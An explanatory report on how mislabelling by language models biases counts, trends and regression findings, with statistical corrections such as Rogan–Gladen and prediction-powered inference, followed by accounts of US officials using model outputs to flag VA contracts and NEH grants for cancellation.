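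### Shared causes and uncertain totals

Errors are independent if finding one wrong record does not change how likely the others are to be wrong. They are unlikely to be independent when the department uses the same model, prompt and definition for every row. If the model wrongly clears a supplier that depends on a single customer, because the definition does not mention such suppliers, it has probably wrongly cleared most other suppliers like it.

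The effect on a total can be large even when the connection between records is weak. Take *n* records, each with a probability *p* of a wrong label, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors in any two records. The variance of the number of errors, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

With 10,000 records and a 5% error rate, the expected number of errors is 500. If the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), the variance is 475 and the standard deviation is about 22. The actual number will then usually be within two standard deviations of 500, or between about 456 and 544.

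Now suppose the correlation is 0.01, which is very weak. If one record is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises only from 5% to about 6%. But the table contains nearly 50 million pairs of records, and their small correlations add up. The last part of the formula becomes about 101, and the standard deviation rises to about 219. The expected number of errors is still 500, but 300 or 700 would no longer be surprising.

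A larger table does not solve the problem. With 100,000 records, the standard deviation is about 1.4% of the expected number of errors if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.01, it is about 44%, the same as for 10,000 records with that correlation. The spread reflects how the result might have differed if the department had chosen another reasonable prompt, model or definition. Adding rows does not average out the effect of that choice, because it applies to every row.

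The value of 0.01 is an illustration, and the correlation in a real table could be higher or lower. Chen and colleagues' results show that errors can cluster strongly within a prompt. Grok 4 Fast mislabelled at least one item in 22% of trials, and those trials averaged 117 wrong labels each. GPT-5 Nano did so in 11% of trials, which averaged about ten wrong labels each.

### The limits of repeated voting

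A common way to reduce errors is to ask for several labels for each record and keep the most frequent one. Suppose each of three votes on a yes-or-no label is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, exactly two votes are wrong 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the votes always share their errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the labels cost three times as much.

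Votes on the same record can be very highly correlated. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgements from seven open models. Each model judged 250 answers to reasoning questions as right or wrong, ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 answers in the balanced part of the test, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

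A set of *N* correlated votes is worth *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*] independent votes. The denominator is the same factor that increased the uncertainty of the supplier total. By this measure, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the test, they were worth 1.34, and the formula implies that an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39.

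Zhang and Martinez also simulated votes from a model that labels about 86% of records correctly:

| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of one vote | Accuracy of the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

At the correlations measured in real models, voting would add about two percentage points at best. The models tested were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading commercial models. But the reason for the limit is more general. Repeating a question averages out random variation in a model's answers but does not remove mistakes the model makes consistently.

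Using different models should help more, since they need not share the same habits, but their errors can still be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model picked the better answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.41 independent votes. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with an average of about 92% for a single model. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single model.

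Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but did not always improve the result. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the eleven votes were worth 3.83 independent votes on the first set, more than for any other group they tested. But the majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models on their own, because the added votes were more often wrong.

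An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It found more shared errors among models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from one company shared about as many errors as leading models from several. Adding a model from a second company may therefore offer less protection against shared errors than it once did.

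Models can agree on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model from the same results and the vote included weaker ones. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote missed a correct answer on about 14% of questions.

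Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities by 15 small models. A model's repeated estimates varied independently around its average, so averaging them removed the random variation. The averages were still wrong, and different models tended to err on the same items and in the same direction. Combining all 15 models would have reduced the bias by a factor of almost four if their biases had been independent, but it barely reduced it.

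Leading models can share many errors and still disagree on thousands of rows in a large table. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models that were right on more than 60% of the questions in a large reasoning test, and found that pairs of them gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Even the highest of these rates is below the 42% or more expected if two models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent. Switching models changes which records are wrong, even if the accuracy stays the same, and Yang and Wang show that this can alter statistical findings.

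Disagreement between models is still useful for finding doubtful records. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models differ, since the instructions are often unclear for these texts. This review would miss errors that all the models share, because three models that wrongly clear a supplier give the same result as three models that correctly clear a safe one.

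## How wrong labels distort totals and statistical findings

Wrong labels distort even a simple count. The model flagged 840 of the department's 10,000 suppliers, so a board paper based on the spreadsheet would report that 8.4% are high-risk. The true share is 4%. The count is too high because the model wrongly flagged more low-risk suppliers than it missed high-risk ones.

### Bias in a count

Flags come from two sources: high-risk suppliers that the model catches, and ordinary suppliers that it flags by mistake. The observed share is the sum of the two:

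prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the supplier table, the share of suppliers flagged as high-risk is 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.084. Mistaken flags (0.048) outnumber correct ones (0.036) because high-risk suppliers are rare.

The direction of the bias depends on prevalence, the true share of positive cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies models that grade other models' answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no label. The paper shows that false positives and false negatives cancel at one particular prevalence, which is one third for the supplier model. The model overstates the share when prevalence is lower and understates it when prevalence is higher. If 60% of suppliers were high-risk, the model would report 56%. Because errors can cancel, a total that matches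 an outside figure is weak evidence that the labels are right.

Wrong labels also distort trends. If the true share doubled from 4% to 8% in a year, the reported share would go from 8.4% to 11.8%, and the board would see a rise of 40% instead of 100%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A department that knows the model's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Write *p* for the observed share, *θ* for the prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The formula for the observed share is then:

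*p* = *θ* × *Se* + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives:

*p* = *θ* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

and solving for *θ* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For the suppliers, this is (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.034 / 0.85, which is 4%.

The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the model separates the two groups. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that flags both groups equally often. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the numerator. The effect is mild when J is 0.85, but when J is 0.2 the error grows fivefold.

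In practice the department has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from records that people have labelled. If it tests 200 high-risk and 200 ordinary suppliers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true value 95% of the time) of about 0.5% to 7.5% for the share of suppliers that are high-risk. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because a small error in that estimate applies to 9,600 ordinary suppliers.

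Reading the records of 400 randomly chosen suppliers and ignoring the model would give a better answer, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Lee and colleagues likewise found, in a test based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, that human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than corrected labels from any of the seven models they tried, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier set of answers, corrected labels from a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, did better than human labels alone. The correction is most useful when a category covers about half the records, so it is poorly suited to a search for rare high-risk suppliers.

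One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is that the test set need not have the same prevalence as the table. Lee and colleagues simulated a table in which half the records were positive, and varied the positive share of the test set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the alternatives they tested became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, also found that the Rogan–Gladen bias averaged less than 0.7 percentage points across such shifts, while the bias of its own method reached 14 points.

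However, the correction works only if the measured error rates also hold for the table being corrected. Suppose the department measured a specificity of 98% on last year's suppliers, whose descriptions were short and clear, but specificity on this year's table is still 95%. The correction then gives 0.064 / 0.88, or 7.3%, which is nearly as wrong as the raw count. If last year's suppliers were harder to label and the measured specificity was 91%, the result is −0.7%. The department would know that a negative share is wrong, but it could easily miss the error in the 7.3% because that figure is plausible.

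### Differences between groups

Analysts often want to know more than a total, for example whether foreign suppliers are high-risk more often than domestic ones of the same size. They usually answer such questions with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one or more explanatory variables.

Random error in the outcome does not always bias a regression. If the model scores risk from 0 to 100, and its errors average zero for every kind of supplier, the estimated differences are right on average but less precise. Errors in yes-or-no labels don't cancel out in this way, because the model can only mislabel a truly high-risk supplier as not high-risk. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups being compared, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). With J at about 0.85, a true gap of 2 percentage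 points would appear as 1.7. This makes real differences harder to detect but does not create false ones.

Error that is related to an explanatory variable does create them. Suppose that half the suppliers are foreign, that 4% of each group are high-risk, and that the model catches 90% of these in both groups. The only difference is that it more often misreads the descriptions of ordinary foreign suppliers:

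| | Domestic | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Truly high-risk | 200 (4%) | 200 (4%) |
| Specificity | 97% | 93% |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 144 | 336 |
| Total flagged | 324 (6.5%) | 516 (10.3%) |

Across the whole table, the model still makes exactly the same mistakes as before, so its accuracy is still 94.8%. But foreign suppliers now appear 59% more likely to be high-risk. In a standard significance test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large is below one in a billion. Chance did not produce the gap, but the test can't distinguish a real difference between suppliers from one created by the model's errors.

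A Rogan–Gladen correction that uses the overall specificity of 95% widens the gap found in the raw labels, giving 1.7% for domestic suppliers and 6.3% for foreign ones. Bringing both back to 4% requires separate error rates for each group.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where grading errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded them. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind because Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model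 removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

High accuracy is no protection against such errors. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug that raised the chance of a side effect, and three ways of labelling their records:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
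| Correct labels | 100% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller had the smallest absolute error, though only slightly smaller than the last one's, and its error was in a predictable direction. The two more accurate labellers would rank as equals on a benchmark, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous.

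Yang and Wang then re-analysed two published studies with newer models. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, which had estimated an effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing from human marks. When eight models marked the same essays, the estimated effect was positive for every model but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose marks correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120B, did not come closest to the human estimate. The second study had found that Russian state television was more likely to credit officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad news. This result held with some models and reversed with others.

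### The "LLM hacking" study

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such distortions change a conclusion. They use "hacking" in the statistical sense, where an analyst's choices produce a wrong finding, deliberately or not. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets of texts such as tweets, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models each labelled the texts using at least five differently worded prompts per task, producing 13 million labels in total. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, all released in 2024 or early 2025, and had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

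The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with one regression on human labels and another on the model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level. The model's labels could show a difference where the human labels showed none, miss one that the human labels showed, or reverse its direction.

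| Source of labels | Finds a false difference | Misses a true difference | Reverses a true difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses with no true difference, and the next two cover those with a true difference. The overall risk, which weights both kinds of hypothesis equally, was about 31% for the strongest models. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

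The 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong, because about half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, which few researchers would do for its own sake, and a result that moves from just under the 5% threshold to just over it counts as a wrong conclusion. The team tested whether uncertainty in the human results affected the figures and found them largely stable.

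The risk of a wrong conclusion varied far more between tasks than between good models, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. It was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. More accurate labels generally meant lower risk, but one set-up with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among human labellers did not predict the risk. Whether a prompt was detailed or contained examples accounted for almost none of the variation that the team could explain. They could explain only 15% of the total variation in risk, so an analyst who knows all these factors still cannot tell which conclusions are wrong.

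Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one, and for 68% of the true differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These figures are high partly because each hypothesis had about 100 combinations, and 100 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate would almost always produce at least one false alarm. An analyst who wants a particular answer would likewise keep trying prompts until one produced it. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

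They also tested 21 remedies, all of which use some human labels. The remedies combined three ways of choosing which texts people label, three ways of using those labels, and, where model labels were still involved, three ways of choosing the model. How the texts were chosen made little difference. What people's labels were used for made a large one:

- **Replacing model labels with human ones where available.** False differences remained at 30% or more, since a few hundred correct labels leave nearly all the errors in place.
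- **Using only the human labels.** With 100 of them, the rate of false differences fell to about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk fell to about 20%, the lowest of any remedy on average.
- **Statistical correction.** One method brought false differences down to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and another, design-based supervised learning, also reduced them considerably. But the share of true differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing.

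Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

The finding that 1,000 human labels beat every use of a model deserves some caution, because the comparison included datasets in which those labels covered as much as 70% of the texts. A sample that large tends to agree with the full set of human labels because it contains much of that set. A department with 10,000 suppliers would not have this advantage, since 1,000 labels would cover only a tenth of them.

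Evidence on newer models is thinner and mixed. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had open models write programs that prepare survey data for analysis. With data prepared by the best model's program, from Gemma 4 31B, six regressions gave exactly the same coefficients as with the correct data. Data prepared by the worst model's program, from Ministral 3 14B, changed an estimated income difference from −£38.64 to +£10.60, although the program ran without warnings and the table looked normal. But Gemma 4 31B was also a grader in Fiedler's biology test, where its raw grades and its shared correction both gave confident results in the wrong direction.

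### Prediction-powered inference

The statistical corrections start from an audit sample, a set of records drawn at random with known probabilities and labelled by people. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample to measure how far the model's average is off, and subtracts that from the model's average for the whole table. For a share or any other mean, the estimate is:

(model's average in the table) + (reviewers' average in the sample − model's average in the sample)

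Suppose reviewers label 500 randomly drawn suppliers, with these results:

| | Reviewers: high-risk | Reviewers: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Model clears | 2 | 462 | 464 |
| Total | 18 | 482 | 500 |

The reviewers rate 3.6% of the suppliers they check as high-risk, and the model labels 7.2% of the same suppliers high-risk, so the model overstates the share by 3.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's 8.4% for the whole table gives a corrected estimate of 4.8%.

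That is closer to the truth than 8.4%, but further from it than the reviewers' own 3.6%. The sample happened to contain fewer flagged suppliers than the table does, and the formula adjusted for this in full, although most flags are false alarms. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem with a weight, *λ*, that controls how far to trust the model:

(reviewers' average in the sample) + *λ* × (model's average in the table − model's average in the sample)

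With *λ* at 1 this is the original formula, and with *λ* at 0 it ignores the model. The best weight is the slope of a regression of the reviewers' labels on the model's labels. In the sample, 44.4% of flagged suppliers and 0.4% of cleared ones are high-risk, so the slope is 0.44. The estimate becomes 3.6% + 0.44 × (8.4% − 7.2%), or 4.1%. (*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a version with an extra factor for tables where the model's average leaves out the audited records. The answer here is practically the same.)

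If 44.4% of the 840 flagged suppliers and 0.4% of the 9,160 cleared ones are high-risk, the table contains about 413 high-risk suppliers, or 4.1% of all suppliers listed.

Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is the same formula with a weight of 1/J. All four estimates can therefore come from the one sample. The margins of error in the table below follow from the supplier model's true error rates:

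| Method | Weight *λ* | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels only | 0 | 3.6% | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.44 | 4.1% | ±1.3 |
| Prediction-powered, original | 1 | 4.8% | ±1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 5.0% | ±2.2 |

For this model and this prevalence, two of the three corrections are less precise than using the reviewers' labels alone. According to *PPI++*, the tuned version should essentially never be less precise than that, because it relies more on the reviewers' labels when the model's are uninformative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the tuned version more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

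The original formula needs a sample from the table itself. If the department used its balanced test set of 400 suppliers instead, the model would flag 190 and the reviewers 200. Because the model flagged fewer, the formula would wrongly raise the estimated share from 8.4% to 10.9%. Rogan–Gladen would give the right answer with the same test set. Which correction is safer depends on whether the department can draw a fresh sample from this year's table or has to rely on old test records.

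### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a related method for regressions. It replaces the model's labels with adjusted values that are right on average for every kind of record. The analyst takes four steps:

1. Draw an audit sample in which each record's chance of selection is known and above zero, and have people label it.
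2. Divide the table into several parts. For each part, train a small statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other columns, using only audited records from the other parts.
3. Give each record an adjusted value. For a record outside the sample, this is the prediction. For an audited record, it is the prediction plus (human label − prediction) divided by the chance of selection.
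4. Run the regression on the adjusted values.

In a table where each supplier had a 5% chance of being selected for audit, a flagged supplier for which the small model predicts 0.43 gets one of three values. The value is 0.43 if nobody audited the supplier, 0.43 + 0.57/0.05 = 11.83 if reviewers found it high-risk, and 0.43 − 0.43/0.05 = −8.17 if they found it ordinary. The last two values make no sense as labels, but each audited supplier represents 20 suppliers, and averaged over many suppliers these values cancel any error in the predictions. If the small model had wrongly predicted 0.60, the audited suppliers would bring the average back down to 0.43.

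This works however biased the language model is, because the audited records are chosen at random. In the two-group example, auditing the randomly selected foreign suppliers would expose the extra false alarms and cancel their effect. Auditing only the records that looked suspicious would not work, because errors in records with no chance of selection would never be corrected.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with language models that are now old, using 100 human labels for each dataset. On one set of possible misinformation, the model was right 78% of the time. Its raw labels misstated the share of misinformation by nine percentage points, and 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true share less than 1% of the time. Correction removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error after correction was 4.3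 points, slightly lower than the 5.0 points for the human labels alone. On a set about emotions, the raw labels had a slightly smaller typical error than the corrected ones, because their bias was small and the estimates based on them varied less.

The original method covers regressions in which the label is the outcome. If the department wanted to know whether high-risk suppliers deliver late, the label would be an explanatory variable, and the department would need a different version of the method. Fang and colleagues demonstrate software packages for both corrections, *ppi_py* and *dsl*.

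### The cost in missed effects

Studies disagree about whether corrected model labels are better than human labels alone. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, tested two corrections, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, on four datasets with labels from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. On average, both corrections came closer than human labels alone to the coefficients that a full set of human labels would give. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on one dataset it did worse than both that method and human labels alone at every sample size, and the team could not explain why. Both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

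Baumann and colleagues, in contrast, found that human labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed differences. The two results are partly compatible because the studies measured different things. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured the distance from the right coefficient, while Baumann and colleagues counted conclusions on either side of a threshold, and a modest gain in precision may change few of those conclusions. Both groups agree that a correction cannot make 500 human labels as informative as 10,000.

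The loss of statistical power can be large. Suppose the department has 5,000 domestic suppliers, of which 4% are high-risk, and 5,000 foreign suppliers, of which 6% are. If all 10,000 labels were right, a significance test would detect this difference more than 99% of the time. With only 500 audited suppliers, half from each group, it would detect it about 18% of the time. Adding the model's labels with a well-tuned correction raises this to about 26%. The department would still usually find no significant difference, and might wrongly conclude that none exists.

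With the raw labels, the department would detect this difference about 84% of the time if the model were equally accurate for both groups, so analysts are tempted to skip the correction. But the raw labels would also have shown the earlier gap, which did not exist, and the department cannot tell the two situations apart without an audit sample. The corrected interval is wide because 500 checked records are too few to measure a small difference precisely.

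An analyst could try to avoid human labels altogether. Zhang and Martinez describe a statistical model that estimates prevalence and error rates from repeated answers alone. A common version assumes that repeated answers are independent, and its 95% intervals for the rate at which models wrongly accept an answer contained the true value in none of 42 settings. Their own version allows for correlation between answers, and its intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on the balanced part of their test. However, it needs a language model that separates the two groups well, and it depends on assumptions about how that model errs that a random audit sample does not require.

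### Single records stay wrong

None of these corrections fixes the labels on individual records. From prediction-powered inference, the department learns that about 413 suppliers are high-risk, but not which ones. Design-based supervised learning produces a value for each record, but a value of 0.43 or −8.17 doesn't help someone decide whether to pay an invoice. Zhang and Martinez also found that when a model separated the groups poorly, adding human labels in their own method improved the estimate of prevalence but not the classification of individual items.

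Reviewers would correct the 22 wrong labels they found in the sample of 500, but about 500 other wrong labels would remain in the spreadsheet. Although the total in the board paper would be accurate, each remaining error could still delay a payment to an ordinary supplier or let a risky supplier through.

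## How wrong labels reach decisions: two US government cases

Although 94.8% of the model's labels are right, only 360 of its 840 flags (43%) are. If the purchasing department holds back payment to every flagged supplier, 480 ordinary suppliers will go unpaid. In 2025, US officials used language models to help build similar lists, first of contracts and then of grants that they might cancel. In both cases, the instructions and the people handling the list affected the outcome at least as much as the model's mistakes did.

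### Why an accurate model can produce a mostly wrong list

The table has 400 high-risk suppliers, so even if the model flagged all of them, the 480 wrong flags would make up most of the list.

The next table applies the same model, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, to 10,000 suppliers at different levels of prevalence.

| High-risk suppliers | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
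|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| 400 (4%) | 360 | 480 | 43% | 94.8% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 93.5% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |

Accuracy is highest in the top row, where about 85% of the flags are wrong. To reach 90% precision with 400 high-risk suppliers, the department would have to cut the wrong flags from 480 to 40, which requires a specificity of 99.6%. Few models achieve that on a loosely defined category, so organisations usually have people check the list.

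### How a list affects the people who review it

Reviewers who see only the flagged suppliers can remove wrong flags, but they cannot find the 40 high-risk suppliers that the model cleared. They can also miss wrong flags. If they catch half of the wrong flags and keep all the right ones, 240 of the 600 suppliers left on the list are ordinary.

A deadline limits how much they can check. One person reviewing 840 flags in an eight-hour day has 34 seconds for each. Suppose the department has time to review only 200 of them, chosen at random. If a flag stands unless someone objects, about 366 ordinary suppliers will lose their payments without any review. If a flag has no effect until someone confirms it, those suppliers will be paid, but so will about 274 high-risk ones that the model correctly flagged.

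Ranking determines which records people read before time runs out. It also presents the top records as the likely candidates before anyone has looked at them. If the department sorts the list by a figure the model extracted, such as contract value, errors in that figure also change the order of review.

Many tools also write a short reason beside each label. This saves time, but a model can write a plausible reason for a wrong label as easily as for a right one. The reason isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same model and the same text as the label. A reviewer who reads only the reason can't tell whether it is true of the supplier, even if it makes sense.

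Both government cases involved some of these pressures, but neither shows how large the effects are. Measuring them would require comparing reviewers who saw the model's labels with reviewers who did not.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025, a presidential order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created in January, sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of a contract-reviewing script on his second day. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the script and the list of contracts it flagged,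 and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all considered the script flawed.

The script first used an OpenAI model to extract details from each contract, such as its number and total value. It then used the model to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. Both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of the document (a few pages). The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

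The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These contracts alone would have added about $37 billion to the column's total, and a simple check for repeated values would have exposed the problem. ProPublica found that the model sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page. In other cases, the script gave it an outdated version of the contract, so even a perfect reading would have produced the wrong value. The model did not need to extract these figures, because accurate ones were available in public databases such as USASpending.

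Many of the doubtful flags resulted from the instructions. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but gave it little information about how the department works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was several steps removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it themselves. The first reason is consistent with the prompt, so a more capable model might well have flagged the same contract. Lavingia also told the model to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), without defining the term. The model flagged very few contracts for this reason, probably because the first pages of a contract rarely mention the subject.

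The 10,000-character cut-off was partly outside Lavingia's control. The experts pointed out that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, and Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model the department already had under contract. But he could have split long documents into parts, or had the script send a person any contracts with too little information.

One contract shows what happened without such a rule. The model entered "not found" in every field it was supposed to extract, but flagged the contract anyway. The reason it generated cited a lack of evidence of essential medical work and an assumption that the contract covered administrative support. The contract was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, which the document described as critical safety devices. The row of "not found" entries would have shown a reviewer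 that the label was worthless, but the reason alone might have seemed sensible.

Other flags resulted from human choices about which mistakes to avoid. ProPublica found that every clarification added to the prompt in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought one set of additions probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Such changes tend to raise sensitivity but lower specificity, so the model wrongly flags more contracts.

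The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their services as easy for VA staff to take over. Lavingia later acknowledged that some of this work might be better left with contractors, and that a hiring freeze prevented the department from hiring people to do it. A reviewer could have agreed with the reason for flagging any one contract without noticing that the department could not take on the work of all of them.

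Lavingia and the department both reply that the model's output did not determine which contracts were cancelled. Lavingia said that he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that no contract was cancelled without human review, and that staff later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. According to a later ProPublica report, the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described several levels of review by the specialists responsible for each contract, contracting officials and senior leaders. He also said that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

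These replies are plausible, but outsiders have had little way to test them. Many people inside the department told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were also on the model's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The overlap does not prove that the list caused the cancellations, because the department was reviewing all its contracts. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancellations in total and complained that the lists the department had given them were incomplete and contained significant errors.

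There is some evidence of how review worked under pressure, but it predates Lavingia's script. One employee recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a contract DOGE had picked out. An internal e-mail limited each justification to 255 characters, about two short sentences. Under such rules, a contract is cancelled unless somebody defends it quickly and briefly. The department's description of its reviews suggests that staff may have had more time with the model's list.

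### Grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities

The second case is much better documented, because it went to court. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. In early April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and the evidence included internal e-mails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (7 May 2026), Judge McMahon described how officials chose which grants to cancel.

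NEH staff made the first list, rating grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or not applicable by how much they seemed to involve DEI and related subjects. On 12 March 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience awarding grants or assessing humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

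Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. For each grant, he pasted in the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

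The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, gives a longer version of the prompt in its list of court exhibits. This version includes an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Some of the answers that McMahon quotes use those phrases, so either ChatGPT ignored the instruction or Fox did not include it every time.

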